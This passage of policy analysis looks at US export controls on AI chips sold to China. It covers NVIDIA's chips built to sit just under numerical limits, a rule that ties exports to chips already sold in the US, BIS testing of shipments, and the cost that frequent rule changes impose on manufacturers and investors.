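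Any numerical limit also gives manufacturers a reason to design a chip that just meets it, as NVIDIA did with the A800, the H800 and the H20. To prevent this, the January rule covers only chips already on sale in the United States and lets China receive at most half as many of each as American customers do. A chip designed for China alone would fail both conditions. A similar rule for inference-only chips could require manufacturers to sell the same chip at home, so that they couldn't make an easily repurposed version for export.

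BIS also requires an independent American laboratory to test a sample of each shipment and confirm that the chip's speed, bandwidth and memory match the application. These tests are quick and inexpensive because they check numbers on a data sheet. Measuring the training penalty is much harder, because the result depends on who tries to train on the chip and how long they have. But the H20 would always have passed a specification test, while a team trying to train on it would have found within days that its main drawback was being slow.

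A definition has to last as long as the investments that depend on it. The United States changed its rules for China in 2022, 2023, 2024, 2025 and twice in 2026, and Chatham House complains that allies can't plan around them. NVIDIA could absorb a $4.5 billion loss when the government withdrew permission for the H20, a chip the company had designed to comply with the rules, but a start-up making inference-only chips could not. Its investors would want some assurance that the exemption would survive the next change of policy. An exemption would also be a risk for the government, which can't recall chips after they have been exported. The licence requirement of April 2025 stopped further sales of the H20 but didn't affect the roughly one million that NVIDIA had probably already delivered.
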